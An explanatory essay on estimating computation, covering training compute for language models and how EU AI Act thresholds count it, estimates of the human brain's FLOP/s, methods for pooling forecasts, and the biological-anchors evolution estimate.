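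When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. It tested the method by hiding the compute of known models one at a time and estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9e24 FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5e25. Algorithms improve over time, so a newer model may reach the same score with less compute. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models.

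### Adding up the stages

The formulas above cover one stage of training at a time. The compute of a finished model is a sum:

total = pretraining + reinforcement learning + synthetic data + other fine-tuning.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that earn a reward. Synthetic data is training text that a model wrote.

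Until about September 2024, estimators could ignore the compute used after pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that most language models then used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. New methods for training reasoning models changed this by making tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

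| Model | Released | Compute after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Typical language model | Before September 2024 | About 1% of the total |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | About 5% of chip-hours, on top of V3 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Perhaps a fifth to a half of chip-hours |
| Composer 1.5 | 2026 | More than half |

The R1 figure is based on DeepSeek's own reports. Willison quotes 2.788 million H800-hours for all of V3's training. The summary page *DeepSeek R1* lists another 147,000 for R1, of which 101,000 went to R1-Zero, a precursor that DeepSeek trained with RL.

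The figure for Grok 4 is much rougher. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it used ten times as much compute for RL on Grok 4 as on Grok 3. Grok 3 reportedly took 200 million GPU-hours, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 46 million hours higher. If pretraining was the same for both models, that increase is nine times Grok 3's RL, so Grok 4's RL took about 51 million hours, a fifth of its total. But xAI's launch slides showed RL using about as much compute as pretraining, which would make RL half of the total. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, Cursor said that RL for its coding model Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining the base model.

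RL's share of chip-hours overstates its share of the FLOP, because during RL a model spends much of its time generating text, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilization for RL in the body of their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix. Compared with 23% utilization for pretraining, a chip does 2.3 times fewer FLOP per hour in RL at the geometric midpoint of the first range, and 7 times fewer at that of the second. A model that spent equal chip time on both stages would therefore have done 30% or 12% of its FLOP in RL.

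Counting operations is harder in RL as well. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, at 2 FLOP per parameter, while learning from it takes the usual 6, so

C ≈ P × (2 × tokens generated + 6 × tokens learned from).

Developers seldom publish either number. This mattered little when RL was 1% of the total, because a factor-of-3 error in the RL estimate changed the total by at most 2%. If RL is half of the total, the same error can double the total or cut it by a third.

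### Experiments and failed runs

A company's total also includes experiments, failed runs and unreleased models, which already dominated OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's research computing spending nearly doubled in 2025, to a projected $9 billion. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks its total development compute was probably higher. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, companies spend heavily on experiments because they want to find the best training recipe before committing to a long pretraining run.

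The chip-time formula also works for a whole company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025. A fleet averaging 900,000 H100 equivalents and running all year at 30% utilization would do about 8e27 FLOP. A training run the size of Grok 4's would use about 6% of that, although some of the fleet serves customers and isn't available for training.

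### What counts under EU law

European Union law specifies which stages to add. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a lower threshold of 1e23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, if it can generate language, images or video. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) confirms that the lower threshold still applied in July 2026.

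Only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters counts toward the 1e23 threshold. For the 1e25 threshold, the Act uses cumulative compute, and the Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

| Counts towards 1e25 FLOP | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Evaluations and safety tests |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
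| Training any existing models whose weights the developer merged or built on | Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model imitates |
| Any other compute that directly updates the parameters | Training separate reward models |
| | Research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something |

Neither list names RL, but it counts because it updates the parameters. The last exclusion removes most of a company's research compute from the legal total. Epoch AI has raised the question of whether a small model's training compute should include the training of a larger model that generated its data. Under the rules, it need not, but the compute used to generate the data does count if the data is private.

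Developers may use any method if, in their best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30%, and they must document their assumptions and uncertainties. This accuracy is hard to achieve with the chip-time method. If utilization could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, that uncertainty alone uses up almost the whole margin, and Denain and Wu's range for the H800 exceeds it. A developer can measure its own utilization, but the Commission's worked examples assume 50%. In one of them, a language model with a billion parameters uses 370,000 H100-hours, which gives 6.5e23 FLOP. By the operations formula, using that much compute would have required about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as for any other model in the guidelines. Either the true utilization was far below 50%, or the hours included other work.

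### Near the threshold

The Commission expects developers to estimate cumulative compute before the main pretraining run begins. If the estimate exceeds 1e25 FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining the method. If it is lower, they should keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life, because later training by the same developer adds to it. For estimates between about 7.7e24 and 1e25 FLOP, a 30% error could put the true total over the threshold, but the guidelines still ask only for monitoring.

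A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but the obligations apply while the Commission considers the argument. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

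Models near 1e25 FLOP are often hard to place above or below that line. In 2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models above it and another 22 that it considered probably below but could not rule out. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 took 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4 would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4e24, but Epoch AI lists it at 1.0e25 because it assumes the model took at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor.

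The leading models are also far above the line, with Grok 4 at about 50 times the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. According to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), an internal note had listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026.

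### A case where reinforcement learning decides

Suppose a developer pretrains a model the size of Qwen-2.5 72B, which takes 7.9e24 FLOP by a reliable count of operations. It then plans 10 million H800-hours of RL, roughly the chip time that pretraining took. At the H800's peak speed of 9.89e14 FLOP/s, RL will use 3.6e25 FLOP multiplied by its utilization. The model's total compute exceeds 1e25 FLOP if RL adds more than 2.1e24 FLOP, which requires a utilization above 5.9%. The table treats each of Denain and Wu's two ranges for RL as the 80% range of a lognormal.

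| Utilization in RL | Central estimate for RL | Central total | Chance of crossing 1e25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 3.6e24 | 1.15e25 | 84% |
| 1% to 10% | 1.1e24 | 9.0e24 | 24% |

Pretraining is the larger term in both rows, but a more precise estimate of it would not settle whether the model crosses the threshold. For that, the developer needs a short test run that measures utilization in RL. Without one, the first row would support notifying the Commission before training starts, since the guidelines ask for this when crossing the threshold is reasonably likely, while the second would support monitoring.

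Synthetic data could also decide whether the total exceeds 1e25 FLOP. Suppose the second row is right, and the developer also has a model of the same size write 10 trillion tokens of private training data and keeps the best trillion. Writing all 10 trillion takes 2 × 72 billion × 10 trillion = 1.4e24 FLOP, which raises the total to 1.05e25. Counting only the tokens it kept would give 9.2e24, but the discarded tokens also count under the guidelines.

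If a different company does the RL, the sum no longer applies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company modifying someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. A third of 7.9e24 is 2.6e24 FLOP, which corresponds to 7.4% utilization, so the two ranges for RL again lead to opposite answers. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is 3.3e24 FLOP, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains.

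## Several methods for estimating the brain's computing power

Forecasters estimate the brain's computing power, in FLOP/s, because the brain is the only known system that can do everything people can, so it is a rough guide to what a comparable AI would need. Published estimates run from about 1e12 to 1e43 FLOP/s. Nobody has records for the brain like those DeepSeek published for V3, which let outsiders calculate its training compute in two ways and find out why the answers differed.

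For the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the brain's computing power in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* The report aimed to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough, with the right software, to do any mental task a human brain can do, rather than the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that this number is enough to build a bridge but not how many bricks a better design would save.

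| Method | Calculation | FLOP/s | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes arriving at synapses per second × FLOP per spike | 1e13 to 1e17 | Range, with a best guess near 1e15 |
| Functional, simple model of the retina | Retina's computation × size of brain relative to retina | 1e12 to 1e15 | Range |
| Functional, neural networks that imitate the retina | Same scaling | 1e16 to 1e20 | Range |
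| Functional, visual cortex | Image classifier's computation ÷ share of brain it replaces | 1e13 to 3e17 | Low, middle and high cases |
| Limit | Brain's power ÷ least energy per operation | 1e19 to 7e21 | Upper bounds only |
| Communication, network links | Spike arrivals × supercomputers' FLOP/s per link followed | 1e16 to 3e17 | Range |
| Communication, chip comparison | Brain's data traffic compared with a chip's | Up to 1e14 | Rough ceiling |

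### The four methods

The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts. Neurons send electrical pulses, called spikes, to each other through junctions called synapses. The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average, so 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. At the low end, one FLOP per arriving spike is enough to add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith's high end of 100 FLOP per spike covers a published estimate of 40 FLOP for modelling how a synapse's response changes over time, with some room for other complications. Multiplying the spikes per second by the FLOP per spike gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

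Computing when each neuron fires is a separate term that takes 100 to 1 million FLOP/s per neuron, depending on the model. For 1e11 neurons, the total is again 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. The estimate for learning has about the same upper end, and Carlsmith guesses that other signals, such as those from non-neuronal cells, add little. The three terms add up to 3e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith rounds the sum back to 1e13 to 1e17 because the inputs are so rough.

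That range comes from setting every factor to its lowest or highest value at once. If the ranges for synapses, firing rate and FLOP per spike were independent 90% ranges, the square-root rule would give a product 2.4 OOM wide instead of 4, or about 6e13 to 2e16. The bigger uncertainty is whether the model has the right level of detail. Counting one FLOP per synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, gives 1e17 to 1e18. A neural network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained in 2020 to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron needs about 2e10 FLOP/s, which comes to 2e21 for the whole brain. Including more detail could also make the estimate too high. Counting one FLOP per transistor per clock tick in Nvidia's V100 chip would give 2e19 FLOP/s, but the chip does about 1e14.

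In the functional method, the estimator finds a computer program that does the job of one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, which has about a million output cells. If each cell makes ten detections of an edge or movement per second, at 100 calculations per detection, the cells need 1e9 calculations per second. The brain is 1,000 to a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, energy use or synapses. Neural networks that predict the retina's spikes need 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s for the whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Part of the gap may exist because Moravec counted only edge and movement detection.

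Carlsmith's middle case for the visual cortex starts with an image classifier that uses 1e9 FLOP per image, or 1e10 FLOP/s at ten images per second. It assumes that human-level performance would take 100 times as much, or 1e12 FLOP/s, and that the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, which has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. The task therefore uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, which gives 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith admits that the factor of 1,000 in the high case is more or less invented.

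The limit method starts from Landauer's principle, which sets the least energy physically needed to erase one bit. At body temperature this is 3e-21 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most 7e21 bits per second. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, the limit is 7e21 FLOP/s. The limit falls to about 1e21 if an 8-bit FLOP erases at least eight bits, and to 1e19 if it erases about 500, as in current designs for digital multipliers. The conversion from bits to FLOP is the weak step, since the brain might do something useful with few erasures that would take many FLOP to copy. Several experts thought this very unlikely because the brain's parts waste so much energy, with a single cortical spike releasing more than a billion times the Landauer minimum.

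For the communication method, the research group AI Impacts treated the brain as a network in which each spike arrival follows one link, which gives 2e13 to 6e14 links per second. Eight leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each link they could follow per second, and applying this ratio to the brain gives 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. Another version compares data traffic. The AI researcher Paul Christiano roughly estimated that the brain moves about a tenth as much data as a V100 chip over short distances and a three-hundredth as much over long ones, which suggests that it computes no more than the chip's 1e14 FLOP/s. But matching the memory in the brain's synapses would take 3,000 to 30,000 such chips, which together perform 3e17 to 3e18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check the communication estimates closely and gives them little weight.

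Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is required at under 10%. He reached these probabilities by judgement rather than with a pooling formula, and they are compatible with a very wide distribution. A lognormal with a median of 1e15 and exactly 10% of its probability above 1e21 has a standard deviation of 4.7 OOM. The 1e15 figure later became an input to forecasts of AI training.

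### Levels of brain emulation

An older set of estimates covers the computing power needed to emulate a brain, which means copying its internal workings rather than just matching its abilities. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, made these estimates for different levels of detail. Carlsmith reproduces their figures, as does AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s |
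|---|---|
| Averaged activity of groups of neurons | 1e15 |
| Network of spiking neurons | 1e18 |
| Electrical behaviour inside each neuron | 1e22 |
| Chemical reactions of the metabolism | 1e25 |
| States of protein complexes | 1e27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 1e43 |

In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to lie between spiking neurons and metabolism, which differ by 7 OOM in compute. The 2008 projections put the first $1 million commodity computer able to run the emulation in 2042 for spiking neurons and 2087 for metabolism.

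Only one of these levels can be the coarsest that works, so a forecaster should give each level a probability and mix their estimates using those probabilities. Averaging the exponents of the six levels instead gives 1e25, which happens to match the estimate for one level. Dropping the molecular level would cut that average to about 2.5e21, even though the compute needed at the molecular level doesn't affect whether a coarser level works. Emulating a system can also take far more compute than the system itself performs, as it would for the transistors of a V100 chip, so an emulation estimate can exceed the Landauer limit without contradiction.

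### Three ways to pool two distributions

Suppose a forecaster wants to combine Carlsmith's mechanistic range, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, with the range from neural networks that imitate the retina, 1e16 to 1e20. If each is the 90% range of a lognormal, the medians are 1e15 and 1e18, and each distribution has a spread s of 1.2 OOM. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of the FLOP/s, and let f₁(x) and f₂(x) be the two probability densities of x.

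The linear pool is a mixture, with weights that add up to 1:

f(x) = w₁ f₁(x) + w₂ f₂(x).

The logarithmic pool raises each density to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

f(x) = c × f₁(x)^w₁ × f₂(x)^w₂,

where c is the constant that makes the total probability 1. For two bell curves with equal spreads and weights of one half, the exponent of the product is

−(x − 15)²/4s² − (x − 18)²/4s² = −(x − 16.5)²/2s² − a constant.

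This is a bell curve centred halfway between the two, with the same spread as each of them.

Full Bayesian updating starts from a prior density p(x), which describes what the forecaster believed before seeing either estimate, and multiplies it by the likelihood of each piece of evidence. If both estimators began with that prior and then used independent evidence, the result is

f(x) = c × f₁(x) × f₂(x) / p(x).

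Dividing by the prior, p(x), avoids counting it twice. If the prior is flat in log space, this means multiplying the two densities without first taking their square roots, and the spread falls from s to s/√2.

| Pooling method | Median | Spread | 90% range | Chance that 1e15 is enough | Chance that more than 1e19 is required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | 3e16 | 1.9 OOM | 3e13 to 4e19 | 25% | 10% |
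| Logarithmic, equal weights | 3e16 | 1.2 OOM | 3e14 to 3e18 | 11% | 2% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 3e16 | 0.9 OOM | 1e15 to 8e17 | 4% | 0.2% |

All three have the same median, but the probability of needing more than 1e19 FLOP/s differs by a factor of about 50. If both stated spreads were right and the errors independent, a gap of 3 orders of magnitude or more would occur in about 8% of cases. That is unusual but not alarming, so comparing the gap with the spreads doesn't settle which method to use.

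When each formula combines two copies of the same distribution, the linear and logarithmic pools return it unchanged, while the Bayesian formula narrows it by a factor of √2 because it treats the copies as independent evidence. That narrowing is justified only if the second copy contains new evidence.

The linear pool is the safest if one account is right and the other is useless. Suppose the true figure is 1e20, near the top of the range from the retina networks. The linear pool gives that value half as much density as the retina account does, the logarithmic pool gives it a sixteenth as much, and the Bayesian update gives it about one seven-hundredth as much. If the true figure is 3e16, halfway between the accounts, the linear pool does no better than either account alone, while the logarithmic pool gives it twice as much density and the Bayesian update three times as much. The logarithmic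 pool and the Bayesian update, which are narrower, therefore gain a small factor in density when the true figure lies between the accounts and lose a much larger one when only one account is right.

None of these pools can reproduce Carlsmith's view that 1e15 is more likely than not to be enough. The mechanistic account puts the chance at exactly 50% and the retina account puts it below 1%, so no weighted average of them can exceed 50%. Carlsmith's figure also reflects the possibility that brain-like models are wasteful. If the question is how much compute is enough, a sound argument for a low figure makes the higher ones irrelevant, as when taking a minimum. For example, if one argument that 1e15 is enough has a 50% chance of being sound, and an independent one has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 60%. If the question is how much compute a faithful model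 of the brain would need, the accounts are rival answers and should be mixed.

### Why a bound should truncate

The limit method gives a ceiling on the answer, with no information about how far below the ceiling the answer lies. In a Bayesian update, its likelihood is therefore 1 for every value up to the bound B and 0 above it. Multiplying by this cuts off the top of the distribution and rescales the rest:

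f(x given x ≤ B) = f(x) / F(B) for x ≤ B, and 0 otherwise,

where F(B) is the probability that the distribution already gave to values up to B.

For the linear pool above, the limit of 7e21 removes only 0.04% of the probability, so the median stays at 3e16. Averaging the limit in as a third estimate would raise the central figure to (15 + 18 + 21.8)/3 = 18.3 in log space, or 2e18, about 60 times higher. A weaker limit would distort the average more. Carlsmith mentions the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram computer could do at most 5e50 operations per second. Averaging that figure with the two estimates gives 8e27, a million times the tighter limit.

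Truncation matters more for a wide distribution. If a forecaster spread the probability evenly in log space from 1e15 to 1e43, the range of the emulation levels, 76% of it would be above 7e21, and truncating there would lower the median from 1e29 to 3e18. Since the step from bits to FLOP is uncertain, a forecaster who is 90% sure that the bound holds can give the truncated distribution 90% weight and the original 10%, which leaves 7.6% of the probability above the bound.

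### How independent the methods are

Agreement among the four methods would be weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them use the same inputs. The clearest case is the mechanistic method and AI Impacts' communication estimate, which both start from the number of spikes arriving at synapses per second. The first multiplies that number by 1 to 100 FLOP, and the second by 500 to 600. If neurons fire ten times as often as Carlsmith assumes, both answers are ten times too low, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

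The methods are also linked in less obvious ways. Scaling up from the retina by synapses uses the same synapse count. Carlsmith based the firing rate mainly on estimates of how much energy spikes use, so the mechanistic method depends partly on the brain's energy budget, which is also the basis of the limit method. Carlsmith chose the ranges for every method, often after talking to the same experts, and warns that these experts were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards low figures.

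The problem of shared assumptions is worse among published estimates. Carlsmith lists nine from 1989 to 2017 that assign a unit of computation to each spike arrival. They range from 1e12 to 1e17, mainly because they assume different synapse counts and firing rates. If their shared approach is wrong, none of them is a good guide.

A simple model shows how much confidence this should cost. Suppose each estimate has the uncertainty of Carlsmith's three factors, which gives it a spread of 0.74 OOM. The nine estimators make separate errors about synapses and firing rates but share the error in the FLOP per spike, which has a spread of 0.61 OOM. The correlation ρ between any two estimates is then two thirds, and the average of n estimates has a spread of

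s × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n) = 0.74 × √((1 + 8 × 2/3)/9) = 0.62 OOM.

The average of the nine estimates has about an 11% chance of being off by more than a factor of ten. Assuming the estimates are independent would give the average a spread of 0.74/√9 = 0.25 OOM and put that chance at 1 in 18,000. Because the estimates are correlated, even a thousand more of the same kind could not reduce the spread below 0.61 OOM.

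The remedy is to estimate a shared input once. The mechanistic and communication methods can use a single distribution for spike arrivals, centred on 1e14 per second, so that only the multipliers are pooled. The midpoint of Carlsmith's range is 10 FLOP per arrival, while the figure derived from supercomputers is about 550. Nearly all of the disagreement between the two methods comes from these multipliers, so evidence about them would help more than another count of synapses. The supercomputer figure depends on the dubious assumption that evolution balanced calculation and communication in the same way as computer designers.

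### Evidence from pooled forecasts

The brain's true requirement is unknown, so nobody can test which pooling method estimates it most accurately. Researchers have tested pooling on forecasts of yes-or-no events, whose outcomes are known. For such events, the logarithmic pool with equal weights is the geometric mean of the odds, p/(1 − p). Forecasts of 10% and 0.1% have odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 999. Their pooled odds are about 1 to 95, or a probability of 1.0%, while the plain average of the two forecasts is 5.05%. If the lower forecast falls to 0.01%, the logarithmic pool falls to 0.33%, but the plain average falls only to 5.005%.

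Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared several ways of pooling forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of the odds beat both the plain average and the median. An "extremized" version, which raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1 and so moves the probability away from 50%, did better still. The reasoning is that each forecaster is too cautious because they have only part of the evidence. *Aggregating forecasts* reports best-fitting powers from 1.161 to 3.921 and notes that the real data violated the method's statistical assumptions. Seaver (1978) tested 11 groups of four people on 100 trivia questions and found little difference between the plain average and the geometric mean of the odds. The probabilities in that test lay between 5% and 95%, where the two methods usually give similar answers.

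A larger comparison used 847 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, with a median of 78 forecasters per question. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better for both.

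| Pooling method | Brier, recent forecasts weighted more | Log, recent forecasts weighted more | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Same, extremized with a power of 2.5 | 0.115 | 0.386 | 0.131 | 0.430 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Plain average | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |

The geometric mean of the odds beat the plain average on every measure, but giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the Brier score about twice as much as changing the pooling method. Extremizing hurt the log score, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A later comparison on 330 questions found a smaller advantage for the geometric mean, with a Brier score of 0.090 against 0.094 for the plain average and a log score of 0.290 against 0.310. Eric Neyman more recently derived the extremizing power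 from the number of forecasters instead of fitting it to past results. This power approaches √3, or about 1.73, for large groups, and the method also did well on Metaculus questions.

The plain average has a different justification. When forecasters use rival models and exactly one is right, it is a mixture of their answers:

P(event) = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are the probabilities that each model is right. Suppose one model implies a 10% chance of a disaster, the other implies 0.01%, and both models are equally plausible. The chance of disaster is then 5%, and the geometric mean of the odds, 0.33%, would be 15 times too low. Someone calculating the expected harm would underestimate it by the same factor.

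The plain average also limits how much worse its log score can be than any one forecaster's. The pooled probability is at least w₁P₁, the first forecaster's weight times their probability, so its log score can be worse than theirs by at most −ln w₁. The same holds for the other forecasters with their own weights. With two equally weighted forecasters, the average can score at most ln 2, or about 0.69, worse than the better one. The geometric mean of the odds has no such limit, because one forecaster who is confidently wrong can pull it arbitrarily close to zero.

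### Pooling estimates of the brain's compute

The Metaculus results apply only partly to compute estimates. When dozens of forecasters read different news about the same event, each has some private information, so a more confident combined forecast is reasonable. There are only a few methods for estimating the brain's computing power, and they share inputs and disagree about which features of the brain matter. Extremizing their combined estimate would be a mistake, because extremizing corrects for caution among people with separate evidence, and the main danger with shared inputs is overconfidence.

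When forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, the choice of pool typically changes the answer by less than 3 percentage points, and questions in that range provide little evidence about how a pool handles estimates that differ by a factor of 1,000. For the pair of lognormals above, the chance that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough ranges from 4% to 25%, depending on the pool.

Even so, narrower pools can be useful within a single account of how the brain computes, for example to combine two laboratories' independent counts of synapses. But accounts that differ on whether computation happens mainly at synapses or also within each neuron need a linear pool, weighted by how plausible each account is.

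## Adding up the computation done by evolution

One of the inputs to the 2020 biological-anchors forecast is a sum over the nervous systems of all the animals that have ever lived. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calls it the evolution anchor. Natural selection eventually produced human intelligence from the first animals with neurons. If the search methods that people design are about as efficient, training transformative AI should take roughly as much computation as all those animals' brains performed along the way. The estimate is

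time since the first neurons × FLOP/s of all nervous systems alive at one time
≈ 1e16 seconds × 1e25 FLOP/s = 1e41 FLOP,

which is 14 OOM more than the training run of GPT-6 Astra.

The first factor is fairly certain. Cotra dates the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, or 1.9e16 seconds, and rounds this down to 1e16, which lowers the answer by only 0.3 OOM. Most of the difficulty is in estimating the second factor, which is a sum over every kind of animal.

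### Which animals dominate the sum

The largest item in Cotra's sum is nematodes, a phylum of mostly tiny worms. Between 1e20 and 1e22 of them are alive at any time. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so Cotra assumes 1e4 FLOP/s per worm, or 1e25 FLOP/s for 1e21 worms. Today's 7 billion humans, at 1e15 FLOP/s each, perform 7e24 FLOP/s. Leaving them out lowers today's total by 0.23 OOM.

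Tiny animals can stand for the total because there were few humans for nearly all of the period, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed similar. Before farming, fewer than 10 million people were alive, and together they performed less than 1e22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the nematodes' rate. Even if 7 billion people had lived throughout the 10,000 years or so since farming began, they would have performed only 2e36 FLOP, or 0.002% of 1e41.

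Astral Codex Ten's retrospective misstates this anchor in two ways. It gives the total as 1e45 FLOP, which is 10,000 times too high. It also says the anchor correctly treated all animals other than nematodes as a rounding error. But humans today perform 70% as much computation as nematodes, and Cotra says the animals with the fewest neurons and those with the largest brains now do roughly comparable amounts.

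Insects may also account for a non-negligible share of the computation. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that there are 1e19 insects. A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons, though most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Cotra's estimate of 1e4 FLOP/s for a worm with 302 neurons implies 33 FLOP/s per neuron, while the simplest neuron models that Shulman and Bostrom consider take about 1,000. The last two rows of the table combine the lower figures and the higher figures, respectively.

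| Animals | Number alive | FLOP/s each | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes | 1e21 | 1e4 | 1e25 |
| Humans today | 7e9 | 1e15 | 7e24 |
| Humans before farming | Under 1e7 | 1e15 | Under 1e22 |
| Insects, 3,000 neurons at 33 FLOP/s | 1e19 | 1e5 | 1e24 |
| Insects, 100,000 neurons at 1,000 FLOP/s | 1e19 | 1e8 | 1e27 |

Insects could contribute a tenth as much computation as nematodes or 100 times as much. In the second case, the anchor would be about two orders of magnitude too low.

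An error of that size matters fairly little, because Cotra multiplies the sum of 1e41 by a further uncertain factor to allow for the chance that researchers need less computation than evolution used. This factor has a median of 1 and a spread of about 5 OOM, with a longer tail on the low side. The nematode population, uncertain by a factor of 10 either way, has a spread of about 0.6 OOM. By the square-root rule, it contributes little more than 1% of the combined variance, so a better estimate of that population would hardly narrow the forecast.

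### Counting neurons instead of worms

Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate eight years earlier, starting from neurons. They assumed every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, which gave 1e24 insect neurons, then multiplied by ten to cover small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals. They did not count nematodes, which have about 3e23 neurons between them, or 3% of their total of 1e25.

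Estimates of the computation needed to simulate one neuron range from about 1 to 1e10 FLOP/s, depending on how detailed the model is. A simple model needs 1,000 FLOP/s, and models that treat groups of neurons as units need 2 to 3 OOM less. A model that reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour needs about 1.2 million FLOP/s, and one that also divides the neuron into many compartments needs 3 to 4 OOM more than that.

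Their published answer is 1e31 to 1e44 FLOPS, which seems to put Cotra's 1e41 comfortably inside the range. But FLOPS here is a rate, the speed a computer would need to replay a billion years of evolution in one year. The corresponding total is 3.2e7 times larger, since a year has that many seconds. The low end also appears to contain a slip. The paper's own inputs give

1e25 neurons × 1 FLOP/s × a billionfold speed-up = 1e34 FLOP/s,

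which is 1,000 times the printed 1e31. With both corrections the range is 3e41 to 3e51 FLOP, and Cotra's total is slightly below the bottom of it.

Nearly all of that 10 OOM width comes from the choice of neuron model, so a forecaster should mix the results for the different models, as with the levels of brain emulation.

Both estimates also depend on which parts of life they count. There are 4e30 to 6e30 bacteria and other simple cells alive today. If simulating each one took a single FLOP/s, they would add about 5e30 FLOP/s, or 500,000 times the nematodes' contribution. Shulman and Bostrom exclude them because engineers can run computers on electricity and don't need to reinvent cell chemistry. Cotra is less sure, and mentions that for early ancestors with few neurons, simulating their DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. Partly to make up for such omissions,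 Cotra did not lower the anchor to account for ways researchers could improve on natural selection, such as using smaller populations and less noisy tests of fitness.

### The missing environment

The best-known objection to the anchor is that it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, points out that simulating an animal's neurons requires simulating what the animal senses. The Go-playing program AlphaGo, for example, needed a simulated board as well as a neural network. A rerun of evolution would need a simulated world, and Sempere does not know how detailed it would have to be. Minecraft runs on about 5e11 FLOP/s, while simulating a planet with a realistic atmosphere might be far beyond current supercomputers.

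If the environment takes r times as much computation as the neurons, leaving it out makes the total too low by log₁₀(1 + r) orders of magnitude.

| Environment relative to neurons | Increase in the total | New total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 times | 0.04 OOM | 1.1e41 FLOP |
| 0.4 times | 0.15 OOM | 1.4e41 FLOP |
| Equal | 0.30 OOM | 2e41 FLOP |
| 10 times | 1.04 OOM | 1.1e42 FLOP |
| 1e7 times | 7 OOM | 1e48 FLOP |
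| 1e10 times | 10 OOM | 1e51 FLOP |

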